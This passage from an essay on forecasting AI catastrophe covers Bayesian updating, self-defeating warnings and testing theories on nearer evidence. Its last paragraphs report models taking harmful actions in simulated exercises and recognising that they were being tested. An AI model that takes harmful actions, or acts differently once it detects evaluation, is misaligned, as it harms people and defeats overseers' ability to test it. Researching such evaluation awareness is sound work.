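Engineers multiply probabilities in a similar way to estimate the risk of reactor accidents that have never happened, but they can measure how often valves and pumps fail. Nobody has comparable figures for AI. Bengio and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence to tell whether and how the present abilities and tendencies of AI systems would lead to a loss of control.

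Waiting won't help much either. Suppose we think Ada's 10% and Ben's 0.1% are equally likely to be the right probability of extinction by 2036. If the decade passes safely, the probability that Ben's figure was right becomes

$$\frac{0.999}{0.999 + 0.9} \approx 0.53$$

A safe decade would therefore raise our confidence in Ben's figure only from 50% to 53%. Human extinction would be much stronger evidence for Ada's figure, but nobody would be left to use it.

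Forecasts can also change what they predict. Jedlička gives the example of customers who believe that their bank will fail, withdraw their money and so make it fail. A warning about AI could instead prevent the disaster it predicts by frightening governments into taking precautions. People would then disagree about whether the warning had been wrong or had worked. Ada could avoid this by forecasting only what will happen if governments do nothing, but no one could score her forecast if they acted.

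A forecast of extinction therefore can't have an empirical success while it is still useful. People have to test the theories behind it on nearer events, such as how models' behaviour changes as they improve. Ada might predict that reckless behaviour will become more common, or harder to detect, in more capable models, while Ben might predict that it will become rarer as companies correct it.

The early results favour Ben. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally decreased across its released models. In its simulated exercises, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Ada can reply that this tells us little about what they would do in a real system. To answer her, researchers would need exercises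 that a model can't distinguish from reality, and those will become harder to build as models improve.
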